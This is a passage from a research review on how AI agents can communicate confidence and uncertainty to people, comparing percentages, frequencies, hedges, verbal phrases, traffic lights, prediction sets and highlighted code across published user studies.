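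The low starting point also affects how to interpret the successful messages. In the worked example, the microphone saves 92.4 seconds per building for someone who had been obeying the robot, but they could have saved 60 of those seconds by wearing gear everywhere. Guo and colleagues call those 60 seconds reliance loss. In their paper on explanations, they treat a benefit larger than the theoretical maximum as a sign of poor task design, because telling people how common each outcome is could have improved their decisions. A plain warning about the robot's error rate might therefore have produced some of the benefit of the better messages in 2016.

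### Four ways to fail

The two-sensor message is one kind of unhelpful explanation. The table applies the worked example's figures to four kinds, which need different remedies.

| Problem | Example in the town search | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| It repeats the recommendation | "My camera shows no gunmen" after every "safe" report | Add a reading that can disagree with the report |
| It does not bear on whether the agent is right | A description of how the camera processes an image | Give evidence about this building |
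| It leaves no better option | Confidence drops from 85% to 75%, and gear is best at both | Find a more informative signal or offer another action |
| It costs more to check than it saves | A perfect 50-second inspection, which would save 48 seconds | Make the check quicker |

The two-sensor message probably belongs in the first row. According to Wang and colleagues, the robot in that version used only the chemical sensor and the camera, so the reasons given for a "safe" report would normally have been the same two clear readings, whether the report was right or wrong.

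### Can the person verify the answer?

*In Search of Verifiability*, by Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, argues that an explanation helps with a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the AI's recommendation. Its standard is complementary performance, meaning that the person and the AI together do better than either would alone.

Highlighting text in a source lets the reader check some AI answers but not others. If an AI answers that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence giving his birthplace in a trusted source, the reader can check the answer quickly. But if it calls a film review positive and highlights the praise for the special effects, the reader can't tell whether the rest of the review is scathing. The answer may be wrong even if the highlighted words are the real reason the AI gave it.

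An AI may also give the right answer for a bad reason, and a person who notices the flaw may then reject a correct recommendation. Even if they avoid this mistake, they still have to solve the problem themselves, so they save no time. Fok and Weld acknowledge that an obvious flaw can be useful, for example when an AI diagnoses lung cancer from a mark outside the lung.

Fok and Weld's evidence is a table of 29 tasks from earlier studies. In all five tasks where they judged that the explanation enabled verification, it led to complementary performance. It did not do so in 21 of the other 24. The remaining three did show complementary performance, but people had achieved it with only the AI's recommendations and confidence scores. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld made the judgements themselves, when the studies' results were already public. Complementary performance is also a demanding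 standard, since an explanation can improve decisions without making the team better than the AI alone.

The robot experiments show that a person and an agent can together do better than either alone, even when the person can't verify the agent's answers. A person can't verify a building's safety from the number 63%, but the percentage does show which of the robot's answers are more likely to be wrong. In the later study, students who received confidence figures were right more often than the robot itself. Without the robot, the best fixed policy in the published mission was to leave the gear off in every building, which was correct in 11 of 15, or 73%.

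Guo and colleagues similarly object that an explanation that reveals little about the answer can still be valuable if it helps people use what they already know, for example by indicating that the model is unreliable. This matters most when nobody can verify the answer in time. Fok and Weld give the example of predicting whether someone will reoffend, which depends partly on things that neither the decision-maker nor the AI can know. A good probability estimate may be the best any agent can offer in such cases.

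Even perfect verification is of limited use to someone who can't find the right answer without the AI. Fok and Weld imagine an image-labelling AI that is right only 10% of the time but lets people recognize every error. With its help, Avery's accuracy rises from 80% to 82% and Blake's from 50% to 55%. Blake never accepts a wrong label from the AI but still gets 45% of the images wrong, because Blake has to label the images the AI got wrong and is right about only half of them.

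### What checking costs

Whether people check an answer also depends on how much work checking takes. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) propose in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit of being right. An explanation should therefore reduce overreliance when the task is hard and the explanation is easy to check. If checking takes about as much effort as doing the task, people may accept the answer without checking it.

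They tested this with 731 people across five online studies. Participants had to find which of four exits a maze led to, with advice from a simulated AI that was normally right 80% of the time. The explanation was the AI's path, either highlighted on the maze or written as a list of moves such as "left, up, right". Whenever the AI was wrong, its path crossed a wall, so a careful participant could always detect the error.

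The table lists the main comparisons. The estimates appear to be differences in log-odds, and a positive number means more overreliance in the condition named first.

| Comparison | Maze | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation vs highlighted path | Easy | 0.16 | −1.68 to 2.17 |
| No explanation vs highlighted path | Medium | 0.92 | −0.31 to 2.08 |
| No explanation vs highlighted path | Hard | 1.74 | 0.89 to 2.76 |
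| Written path vs highlighted path | Medium | 1.63 | 0.56 to 2.78 |
| Written path vs highlighted path | Hard | 1.63 | 0.69 to 2.57 |
| Bonus of 1 cent vs 50 cents per correct maze | Hard | 0.93 | 0.41 to 1.46 |

The highlighted path clearly reduced overreliance only in the hard mazes, which were 50-by-50 grids. If the estimates are on a log-odds scale, the odds of accepting a wrong answer in the hard mazes were nearly six times as high without the path. The interval for the medium mazes includes both zero and a sizeable benefit, so that result is inconclusive.

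The written and highlighted paths contain the same moves, so an ideal decision maker who could read instantly would value them equally. But people relied on wrong answers more with the written path than with the highlighted one, and an exploratory analysis found no difference between the written path and no explanation. In another study, people could give up part of their pay to get an explanation. They valued the highlighted path at 18.6 credits, or about 1.9 cents, more than the written one.

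Vasconcelos and colleagues recruited the written-path group separately and compared it with people from their first study, so people weren't randomly assigned to the two groups, a weakness shared with the robot experiments. The same is true of an exploratory version in which the path turned blue after crossing a wall. Overreliance fell to zero with that version, but only 15 people saw it. The bonus study is better evidence because each person worked under both bonuses. It also reproduced the benefit of the highlighted path in hard mazes, with a larger estimate of 2.47.

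In *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration*, a review of 50 works, Moghaddam and Alipour (2026) generalize this idea, claiming that explanations reduce overreliance only when they make verification easy relative to the task. They cite one work for this claim, and "only" is too strong. Vasconcelos and colleagues themselves don't know whether their results extend to decisions under inherent uncertainty or to the imperfect explanations that real systems produce.

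The effort of checking doesn't obviously explain the two-sensor result, because reading two extra sentences takes seconds. Keeping track of which reading had been misleading in earlier buildings takes more effort, but the experiment didn't measure it.

### Was there anything left to gain?

In many studies of AI advice, people can already see everything the AI uses. Someone judging a hotel review, for example, has the whole text. Guo and colleagues prove that an explanation computed only from the AI's input and its answer can't help an ideal decision maker who has both, because it adds no information. So designers who expect such an explanation to help are assuming that people miss something in the input or fail to use it.

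The town search is different because the person at the door can't see or hear what the robot's sensors pick up. A microphone reading is new information to them, and so is a confidence figure that depends on it. An explanation of uncertainty can therefore help even an ideal decision maker when it conveys information that the recommendation leaves out.

When people already have the information, the potential benefit depends on how much of it they fail to use. Guo and colleagues estimate this by comparing the best decisions possible from the full input with the best possible from people's unaided answers alone. They applied the method to two earlier studies.

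In the first study, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews, and their unaided answers accounted for only about a fifth of the attainable improvement. Highlighting the words that influenced the AI's prediction raised accuracy by 10 percentage points (95% interval 7 to 13), and showing similar reviews raised it by 8 (4 to 11). In the other study, people judged whether product reviews were positive. The explanations added almost no information beyond what was in people's own answers, and accuracy changed by between −2 and +1 points.

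This fits the idea that explanations help when people have room to improve. But highlighting random words in the hotel reviews also raised accuracy by 7 points (3 to 10), even though random highlights contain no evidence about whether a review is fake. Some of the benefit must therefore have come from something else, such as people reading more carefully or trusting the AI more. Guo and colleagues also made their comparison after the results were known, and there are only two studies.

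Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, tested the idea by asking 421 people to guess house prices alone and then revise their guesses after seeing an AI's prediction. They disguised two of the six facts about each house as "Feature X" and "Feature Y", so an AI that used them had information the participants lacked. Some participants also saw how many dollars each feature had added to or subtracted from the prediction. Others saw the same figures with highlights on the features where the AI added the most information to people's own guesses.

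The prediction alone from the AI that used all six features reduced people's average error by 5.96 percentage points. Adding the dollar figures made no real difference (5.88), but adding the highlights increased the reduction to 6.94. That is an improvement of about one point, in a task the researchers had designed to contain information people lacked.

When the AI used only the four ordinary features, the group with highlights reduced its error by 5.31 points, less than the average of 5.96 across all three groups. If the groups were equal in size, the other two averaged about 6.3. The highlights seem to have helped when the AI had something to add, but they may have done harm when it had less.

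### Objections to the ideal decision maker

The ideal decision maker in these calculations knows how often each message accompanies danger. Participants had to learn this from a few buildings, and at the first door they couldn't know that the microphone was more informative than the camera. A message that is valuable in theory may therefore be useless to someone with little experience of it.

People can also benefit from messages that wouldn't help an ideal decision maker. The message "One in five of my 'safe' reports is wrong, so wear the gear" would tell an ideal teammate nothing new, but in the worked example it would save 60 seconds per building for someone who had been obeying the robot. Guo and colleagues suggest that this kind of explanation could help people who get a distorted version of the available information, and people who have the right beliefs but don't choose the best action.

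Information can also make people's decisions worse. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) acknowledges that real people may misinterpret advice or give it too much or too little weight, whereas an ideal decision maker can always ignore a message, so its value to them is never negative. In the study of product reviews, explaining both possible answers lowered accuracy for beer reviews by 2 points (95% interval −3 to −1).

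The calculation also requires agreement on how bad each error is, and people may have good reasons to disagree. A doctor may consider a missed diagnosis worse in a younger patient than in an older one, which changes the threshold for acting. Guo and colleagues therefore compare messages across all possible thresholds. A message that does at least as well as another at every threshold is the safer choice for a designer who doesn't know how users weigh the errors. Often neither message does, and the designer then has to find out what users care about.

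Perhaps the most serious objection is that a user study can hardly refute the model. If a valuable message doesn't help, one can say that people failed to use it, and if a worthless message does help, that they hadn't been using what they already knew. The model sets a limit on what information can achieve, but to predict how close people will come to that limit, researchers also need a theory of how people read and use messages. They could test such a theory by changing only how the same information is presented, as in the comparison of highlighted and written paths, but with random assignment to both.

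## Stating how sure the agent is, in numbers, words and pictures

An agent that estimates a 90% chance of being right can report this as a percentage, a frequency, a phrase such as "very likely", a coloured light or a list of possible answers. Each form leaves the person with something different to work out before acting. The examples in the table come from the town search.

| Form | Example | What the person still has to do |
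|---|---|---|
| Percentage | "I am 90% confident that this building is safe." | Work out the chance of danger (10%) and compare it with the action threshold |
| Frequency | "I called 200 buildings like this one safe, and 180 of them were." | Do the same, and judge whether those buildings really resemble this one |
| Verbal phrase | "This building is very likely safe." | Turn the phrase into a rough probability first |
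| Colour | A yellow light next to "safe" | Find out which probabilities yellow covers, and whether the threshold falls among them |
| Prediction set | "Safe or dangerous" | Choose among the listed answers, or find an action that suits all of them |

The best evidence on agents that act in the world still comes from the robot experiments. Nearly all the studies below concern question answering or classification, where a person sees an AI's answer and decides whether to accept it.

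### Percentages

A confidence percentage helped the military students who worked with the faulty robot, but they had the chance to learn what the percentage meant over many buildings. Someone who sees "85% confident" under a chatbot's answer has usually had no such practice.

In June 2025, Warren, Eser and colleagues (*When Should I Trust This?*, 2026) showed 5,151 American users of generative AI a screenshot of a single question and answer about caring for a snake plant, a physics calculation or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. The researchers wrote the answers, some right and some wrong, so the experiment didn't test any particular model. Some people saw only the answer. Others also saw a "high" or "low" confidence label, the same label in a more prominent bubble, a percentage (85% or 30%), source icons, or source icons with a sentence about how far the sources agreed.

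People who saw a high-confidence signal rated the answer's accuracy at 3.77 out of 5 on average, against 3.62 for a low-confidence signal. The difference is statistically clear but very small. Even people who saw a low-confidence signal, which for some was an explicit 30%, gave an average rating above the middle of the scale. The percentage didn't seem to affect accuracy ratings more than the other signals did, and people reported slightly less trust with it than with the plain label. The participants had no decision to make and no reason to check the answer, so these ratings don't show how they would have used it.

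Warren and colleagues also interviewed eight AI users, most of whom preferred percentages because they seemed more exact. But the interviewees disagreed about what the percentage measured. Some took it as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was right or the share that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the system had already checked its answer. Several switched between these readings during a single interview.

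A percentage gives an exact amount but doesn't make clear what it is a percentage of, so what a person does next can depend on how they interpret it. Someone who takes 85% to mean that 85% of an answer is right may look for the errors, while someone who thinks the system has already checked the answer may not look for any.

### Frequencies

A frequency shows what the agent has counted and, unlike a percentage, how many cases the figure is based on. An AI that was right in 180 of 200 similar cases and one that was right in 18 of 20 were both right 90% of the time, but a 95% interval for true accuracy runs from about 85% to 93% for the first and from about 70% to 97% for the second. The number of cases matters most to someone who could wait, get a second opinion or combine the AI's answer with what they already know.

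Zukerman and Maruf (2024), in *Communicating Uncertainty in Explanations of the Outcomes of Machine Learning Models*, compared two ways of stating confidence, using a classifier that predicts whether someone is at risk of coronary heart disease. Their 86 participants read descriptions of residents of an imaginary retirement village. For each resident, they saw the AI's prediction with a short explanation and rated from 1 to 7 how likely they were to accept it. Before rating it again, one group saw "the AI is 90% confident" and another saw a version that added how often the AI had been right about similar residents. A third group saw both versions, one after the other.

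The size of the percentage mattered more than its form. Among people who saw only one version, a figure of 90% raised acceptance by 0.50 points on average and a figure of 65% lowered it by 0.25, with no significant difference between the two forms. Although 65% is better than chance, it may have lowered acceptance because people had already been fairly willing to accept the predictions and may have assumed that the AI was more accurate than that. People who saw frequencies also became more willing to accept a prediction based on 200 residents and less willing to accept one based on 20.

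People who saw both versions judged that the frequency would help them make a better decision in 90 of 116 comparisons, against 10 for the percentage alone. But they always saw the frequency second, and it included the confidence statement, so they may have preferred the fuller message. Zukerman and Maruf also chose the figures themselves instead of taking them from the classifier's record, and they measured willingness to accept predictions rather than accuracy, so the study doesn't show that frequencies lead to better decisions.

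### "I'm not sure, but"

A hedge gives even less information than a phrase like "very likely", because it signals doubt without indicating how much. The person has to decide whether the doubt is serious enough to check the answer.

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, tested hedges in medical question answering. Their 404 participants answered eight yes-or-no questions and could use any source they liked. Three of the four groups also saw answers from a fictional search assistant. The researchers had taken these answers from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing in July 2023, choosing four that were right and four that were wrong. In one of these groups, half of the answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". In another, half began with an impersonal one such as "It's not clear, but it seems". The answers were otherwise the same in all three groups.

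People who saw first-person hedges got 72.8% of the questions right, significantly more than the 63.9% for people who saw no hedges. People who saw impersonal hedges got 67.9%, which wasn't significantly different from either group, so the study doesn't establish that first-person wording leads to more accurate decisions than impersonal wording. People without any AI did best, at 74.2%, and took less time.

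The hedges appeared on a random half of the answers, so they carried no information about which ones were wrong. An ideal decision maker who knew this would have ignored them. The estimates in the next table, from Kim and colleagues' exploratory analysis, partly explain why the hedges still helped.

| Group and type of answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Reliance discrimination |
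|---|---|---|---|
| No hedges | 88.5% | 67.0% | +21.5 points |
| First-person group, answers without a hedge | 92.2% | 56.4% | +35.8 points |
| First-person group, hedged answers | 89.2% | 48.0% | +41.2 points |
| Impersonal group, answers without a hedge | 94.8% | 67.2% | +27.6 points |
| Impersonal group, hedged answers | 83.1% | 52.0% | +31.1 points |
| No AI (answers that happened to match) | 77.9% | 35.3% | +42.6 points |

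Hedging an answer made people somewhat less likely to agree with it when it was right and much less likely when it was wrong. The difference is probably due to people checking the answers themselves. In the first-person group, people reported doing their own internet search for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones. A search would often confirm a right answer and expose a wrong one, so a hedge could improve people's choices just by prompting them to search.

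When an answer had no hedge, people in the first-person group also accepted fewer wrong answers (56%) than people in the group that never saw hedges (67%). They may have learned from the hedges that the system was fallible in general, and a plain warning at the start might have had the same effect. This comparison is rough because the estimates come from separate statistical models.

The benefit also depends on how often the system is wrong. In the first-person group, hedging lowered accuracy by 3.0 percentage points when the AI was right and raised it by 8.4 when the AI was wrong. If those effects stayed the same, random hedging would help only with a system that was right less than about 74% of the time. For the impersonal hedge, the corresponding changes were a drop of 11.7 points and a gain of 15.2, so the limit would be about 57%. With a more accurate system, hedges would need to fall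 mainly on its errors to help, as a later section discusses.

People who saw first-person hedges were also less willing to use the system again than the other two groups that had AI. The first-person group more often attributed the doubt to the system's limitations (21%, against 7% in the impersonal group). The impersonal group more often attributed it to a hard question or conflicting evidence.

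### How likely is "likely"?

Phrases such as "likely" indicate a degree of confidence, but each covers a range of probabilities with no agreed limits, so people also rely on their own habits and the situation to interpret them. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) cites earlier research showing that people vary widely in how they interpret the same words, and that expert panels and the public use them differently.

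Suppose wearing the gear makes sense when the chance of danger is above 25%. If the robot reports that a building is "likely safe", someone who takes this to mean an 80% chance that it is safe will leave the gear off, and someone who takes it to mean 60% will put it on, even if they agree about everything else.

Another problem is that language models may not use these words as people do. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, combined earlier surveys into a table of average human readings for 115 expressions. They also asked GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, to answer questions using such expressions, and fitted a number to each expression based on whether the answers were right.

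The method gives an answer the average value, c, of the expressions it contains, and adjusts the values to minimize

−z log c − (1 − z) log(1 − c)

averaged over all the answers, where z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If an expression always appeared alone, this would set its value to the share of those answers that were right. (The full method also pulls similarly worded expressions towards each other.) The table shows some results for SciQ, a set of science questions.

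| Expression | Average human reading | Value fitted to GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| "almost certain" | 92% | 68% |
| "confident" | 90% | 84% |
| "very likely" | 85% | 36% |
| "likely" | 66% | 0% |
| "I think" | 63% | 71% |

A person who read GPT-4o's "very likely" in the usual way would therefore have trusted it far too much, while "I think" deserved slightly more trust than people usually give it. The exact values call for caution, because they run from exactly 0 to 1 and several expressions share the same value, which suggests that the data were sparse or that the researchers rescaled them. Taken literally, the 0 for "likely" would mean that GPT-4o was wrong every time it used the word, which is hard to believe. The values also come from one model on one set of questions.

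A newer model did much better at a simpler task. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues gave nine models lists of simulated probability estimates, for example of a flood, and asked them to choose one of seven phrases from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". Their score runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a model uses stronger words for higher probabilities. GPT-5.4, a 2026 model, scored 0.96, and its phrases were on average within 8 percentage points of the probabilities that experts attach to them. The next best model scored 0.78. These models were describing probabilities they had been given, whereas GPT-4o had been describing its own answers. A model could do well at this task and still be poor at detecting its own errors.

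The nine models also had to describe how precisely the estimates determined the probability, using seven phrases from "completely uncertain" to "completely certain". None scored above 0.40, and they mostly chose moderate phrases such as "somewhat certain". The scoring may be too harsh, however. For a probability near 45%, the standard deviation of the estimates ranged only from about 7 percentage points to under 2, which may be too narrow a range to call for all seven phrases. When the researchers scored the choices by the variance of the estimates instead, GPT-5.4's score rose from 0.37 to 0.57.

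### Soft wording and clear instructions

People use words like "sort of" and "more or less" to be polite as well as to express doubt, and an instruction that contains them can still be easy to follow. In *Potential of Imprecision* (2014), Clark, Bachour and colleagues at the University of Nottingham asked 30 students to build Lego models from the spoken instructions of a simulated agent. The agent was a set of recordings in a synthetic voice, so it made no decisions and had no uncertainty to explain.

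The plain version told students to twist a piece so that a fin pointed towards the desk. The soft version told them to give it "a little bit of a twist" so that the fin was "more or less" pointing that way. The students rated the plain agent as more direct and authoritative, but didn't find the soft one significantly more likeable or friendly. Clark and colleagues found no marked difference in how long students took or how often they asked to hear a step again. With only 30 students, the study could have missed a modest difference, and it didn't report whether the students built the models correctly.

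Both versions told students which piece to move and where to point it, so the action was clear even with the soft wording. By contrast, the robot's two-sensor message was precise but didn't help people decide what to do. Even so, students who heard both versions strongly preferred the plain one to the soft one, and some found words like "basically" condescending.

### Traffic lights

A traffic-light display divides a range of probabilities into two or three bands. This saves people from interpreting a number, but the designer chooses where the bands begin and end. If yellow covers 40% to 80%, it can't help someone whose decision would change at 60%.

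*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems* (Markus, Borowski and Isenhardt, 2026) compared traffic lights with decimals in an office task. The 104 participants played customer-service staff and chose one of eight prepared replies to each of ten emails. A simulated AI ranked the replies, placing the right one first for eight emails and second for the other two. One group saw a coloured light next to each reply, and the other saw a decimal such as 0.57.

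The two emails that the AI got wrong produced opposite results. (The paper is inconsistent about which emails these were, but its description of the scores points to the following two.)

| Email | Wrong first choice | Right second choice | Correct with decimals | Correct with lights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sixth | 0.50, yellow | 0.24, red | 51 of 53 (96%) | 43 of 51 (84%) |
| Ninth | 0.57, yellow | 0.43, yellow | 35 of 53 (66%) | 45 of 51 (88%) |

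The lights seem to have harmed performance on the sixth email, where the red light exaggerated the difference between the replies and may have led people to dismiss the right one. They seem to have helped on the ninth, where the decimals gave the wrong reply a small lead. The two yellow lights hid that lead, which may have encouraged people to read both replies and judge for themselves. Across both emails, the groups did about equally well, with 81% correct for decimals and 86% for lights.

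This is weak evidence for either format. Markus and colleagues tested each email separately, and neither difference would remain significant after a standard correction for the nine tests. The groups also differed on an email that the AI had apparently got right, which the researchers couldn't explain. Everyone saw the ranking with either lights or decimals, so the study can't show whether either format was better than the ranking alone. Workload ratings didn't differ significantly, so the lights didn't clearly make the task easier.

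Other graphics keep more of the information. A quantile dot plot shows a forecast as a set of dots, say 20, each standing for an equally likely outcome, so a person can estimate a risk by counting the dots beyond some limit. Kim and colleagues cite a study of house valuation in which such plots made people slow down and think more analytically.

### Prediction sets

The customer-service AI could instead have offered a short list of replies and let the person choose. A conformal prediction set is a list of this kind. Its length varies from case to case, and it contains the right answer at a rate chosen in advance, such as 90%.

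One common way to build the sets starts with examples whose right answers are known. The designer scores each example as 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right answer, so a higher score means a worse prediction. With 99 examples and a target of 90%, the cut-off is the 90th-smallest score. If that score is 0.8, the set for each new case contains every answer to which the model gives a probability of at least 20%. An easy case might have one such answer and a hard case three or four.

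The guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are poorly calibrated, as long as the new cases resemble the old examples. But it applies to the average over all cases, not to each set. Suppose the robot produces the set "safe" for 60 buildings, of which 10 are dangerous, and "safe or dangerous" for another 40. Ninety of the 100 sets contain the truth, which meets the 90% guarantee. But someone with a 10% action threshold should wear gear in all 100 buildings, because even the "safe" set is wrong one time in six.

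Sets are more useful when there are many possible answers and the person knows something that the AI doesn't. A doctor who gets three possible diagnoses from an AI may rule out two by examining the patient. A doctor who can't tell the three apart still has to guess, or find a treatment that works for all three.

Two controlled studies suggest that sets can help people with some classification tasks. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) ran a randomized trial in which people were more accurate with conformal sets than with fixed-size sets that had the same guarantee. This suggests that varying the length of the list is useful in itself, probably because people can tell from a long list that the case is hard. In *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues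 (2024) compared conformal sets with the AI's single best answer and with a fixed number of its top answers. People did no better with conformal sets on easy images, and sometimes did worse. The sets had some advantage on images unlike those the AI was trained on, especially when the sets were short.

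## Saying why and where the agent is unsure

A percentage, a hedge or a list of possible answers shows how much doubt there is, but not what caused it or which part of the answer it affects. Someone who knew both could check the doubtful part, deal with the cause, or notice that the agent had missed something. To test this, researchers have mostly added reasons to a recommendation with a stated confidence level and checked whether people made better decisions.

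### Do reasons add anything to a confidence level?

Many explanation methods show how strongly each fact about a case pushed a model towards its answer. If the model is unsure, perhaps the explanation would show that no fact pushed it very hard, and people would know to be careful. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) tested this idea in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*. They believed nobody had tested it before on people making decisions with an AI.

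Participants read eight facts about a person from the 1994 US census, such as age, occupation and marital status, and predicted whether that person earned more than $50,000. In the first experiment, with 72 people, half saw the model's confidence, stated as the number of times out of ten that it was right about similar people. These figures closely matched the model's real accuracy. Some participants also saw the model's prediction, while others decided whether to hand the case to the model without seeing its prediction.

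People who saw the confidence figure trusted the model more in the cases where it was more likely to be right, even when they had to delegate blindly. But this didn't make the final decisions more accurate. Showing how much each fact had influenced the prediction had no perceivable effect on whether people trusted the model in the right cases.

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) reports a much larger test, with 1,626 people. The tasks were judging whether beer and book reviews were positive and answering logic questions from a law school admission test. The researchers chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people. They compared showing people only the AI's answer and confidence with also showing them highlighted words or, for the logic questions, a written justification.

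In every task, people working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. But none of the explanations significantly improved on the confidence figure. They often made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects nearly cancelled out.

One of the explanations Bansal and colleagues tested came closer than the others to explaining the AI's doubt. It gave reasons only for the AI's answer when the AI was confident, and also for the alternative when it wasn't. They saw some signs that this made people's agreement with the AI more appropriate, but it didn't significantly improve accuracy over the other explanations.

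Most explanations in these experiments give reasons for the *answer*, so it is not very surprising that people accept more answers, including wrong ones. *Confident Teacher, Confident Student?* (Chiaburu, Haußer and Bießmann, 2024) shows how strong this effect may be. In its experiment, 1,200 people tried to tell apart three similar species of wild bee, first alone, then with an AI, then alone again. The table shows how often they agreed with the AI when it was wrong.

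| Shown with the AI's prediction | Agreement with wrong predictions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 47% |
| Confidence | 52% |
| Confidence and visual features marked as relevant or not (two methods) | 48% and 45% |
| Confidence and three similar images (two methods) | 63% and 69% |

The two methods that showed similar images chose them from the predicted class. A wrong prediction therefore came with three images that seemed to support it, and the explanation could not signal doubt. It might be better to show the three most similar images whatever their class, because a mix of classes would be a warning that the prediction could be wrong.

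Accuracy did not differ noticeably among the six groups, so people who saw similar images probably also accepted more correct predictions. Chiaburu and colleagues don't report how often each group accepted correct predictions, or any significance tests for the differences in the table. They also found that people were no better at identifying bees after working with the AI than before.

#### Understanding the model without catching its errors

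Papantonis and Belle (2023), in *Why not both?*, argue that confidence and reasons do different jobs. They gave 112 people a version of the income task, with the threshold raised to $100,000 to allow for inflation. Everyone first answered alone and then received one of four levels of help, each of which included everything in the level before it:

1. the model's prediction
2. its confidence
3. how often each kind of prediction was right
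4. the influence of each fact, both on this prediction and on average

People given only the prediction did not significantly beat the model's accuracy of 75%. People given any of the other three levels did, but adding reasons did not improve accuracy further, though it did help people understand the model. In the group given reasons, 64% correctly identified the fact that had most influenced a particular prediction. Nobody in the other groups did, partly because they had not seen such information. But the group given reasons was also the only one that did significantly better than the prediction-only group at working out what the model would predict for a new person and which changes to a profile would alter a prediction.

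However, when the questions asked whether a prediction was *wrong*, the group given reasons did no better than the others. People can know which facts a model relies on without knowing when those facts are misleading. The comparison may also slightly overstate the benefit of the reasons, because only people in that group had to pass a short test on reading the explanations to take part. Their unaided accuracy was relatively high, which left less room for improvement.

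*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) supports the same conclusion, but its sample was small, with only about 27 participants implied by the reported test statistics. People answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, and then its explanation. Their accuracy was 49.8% after seeing the answer and 48.8% after seeing the explanation. The researchers had told them that the AI had been right about 76% of the time in the past, so they would probably have done better by following it.

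### A warning needs a better alternative

Zhang and colleagues suggest that their confidence figures failed to improve decisions because participants didn't know enough that the model didn't. Suppose an AI warns people about a share *f* of all cases and is right about a share *a* of those. If people follow the AI everywhere else and decide the flagged cases themselves, getting a share *h* of them right, the team's accuracy differs from the AI's by

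f × (h − a).

A warning therefore helps only if people can do better than the AI *on the cases it flags*. This is what complementarity means in practice, and people's overall accuracy is a poor guide to it. Suppose an AI gets 80 of 100 cases right and flags 20, of which it gets 12 right. A person who takes over the flagged cases and gets half of them right would lower the total to 78, even if that person is right on 75% of all cases. Someone who is right on only 65% of all cases would raise the total to 84 by getting 80% of the flagged ones right.

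People are unlikely to do better on the flagged cases when they have the same information as the model. In the income task, participants saw the same eight facts as the model and, from its training data, how many people in ten with each characteristic had a high income. A profile that was ambiguous to the model was probably ambiguous to them too. Zhang and colleagues tried to give some participants an advantage by withholding marital status from the model and telling those participants that it was missing. But withholding it lowered the model's accuracy only from 84% to 83%, so knowing it can't have helped participants much in correcting the model.

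When an AI is much better at a task than the people using it, explanations can seem to help even though the team does worse than the AI alone. Bansal and colleagues reviewed eight earlier experiments in which explanations had seemed to help, including the income study, and found that the AI alone did better than the team in every one.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
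| Spotting fake reviews | 51.1% correct | 87.0% | 74.6% |
| Spotting fake reviews (another study) | 54.6% correct | 86.3% | 74.0% |
| Predicting income | 65% correct | 75% | 73% |
| Judging nutrition | 46% correct | 75% | 74% |
| Estimating house prices | $331,000 average error | $200,000 | $232,000 |

When an AI is right 87% of the time and people are right 51% of the time, anything that gets people to follow the AI more often will raise their accuracy, even if it makes them worse at noticing its errors. Experiments like these can show that explanations persuade people to follow the AI, but they are weak evidence that explanations help people decide when to disagree with it.

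People have some sense of when they are right. In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020), participants' confidence in their decisions correlated with their accuracy (r = .48 within individuals). People also use this confidence to decide whether to accept an AI's answer. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, each extra point of confidence participants had in their first answer was associated with 42% lower odds of switching to the AI's conflicting answer.

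A warning that the model is unsure may add little when people are already confident in their own answer. Papantonis and Belle found that the AI's help improved accuracy mainly when the person was unsure and the model was confident. When the person was confident and the model wasn't, the help made almost no difference, presumably because these people would have kept their own answer anyway. In this task, the confidence figure seems to have helped people decide when to accept an answer more than when to reject one. When both the person and the model were confident, accuracy fell slightly, and the drop was significant only in the group that also saw reasons.

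A warning can still help a person who knows no more than the agent if they have an option that is safe whether the agent is right or wrong. The faulty robot's teammates had such an option in the protective gear. In the income and bee tasks, the only alternative to the AI's answer was the person's own guess.

### Which part of the answer is doubtful?

A single confidence figure is a crude summary of an answer with many separate claims or twenty lines of code. If only one line is likely to be wrong, marking that line would be more useful. Language models seem well suited to this because they produce text in tokens (words, parts of words or symbols) and assign a probability to each one.

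But an improbable token isn't necessarily a mistake. A model naming a variable may give 30% each to "total" and "sum" and smaller probabilities to a dozen other names. Any name it picks will have a low probability, although all of them would work. The same model may give 95% to "<" where the program needs "<=". Marking the least probable tokens would then flag the harmless name and miss the bug.

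*Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested two kinds of highlighting against plain suggestions with 30 programmers who used an AI that suggested code. One kind marked the tokens to which the model had given the lowest probability, and the other marked the tokens that a second model predicted a programmer would edit. The edit-based highlights helped programmers work faster and make more targeted changes to the code.

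The second kind of highlight is more useful to programmers because it shows where they will probably have to change something. It therefore fits the idea of a decision-facilitating explanation well. Still, the programmers asked for explanations of the highlights to help them find the underlying bug, and for control over how doubtful a token had to be before it was marked. The predicted edits are also only as good as the edits the second model learned from, so if programmers tend to overlook a certain kind of bug, it may not be highlighted.

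#### Whole answers, steps and words

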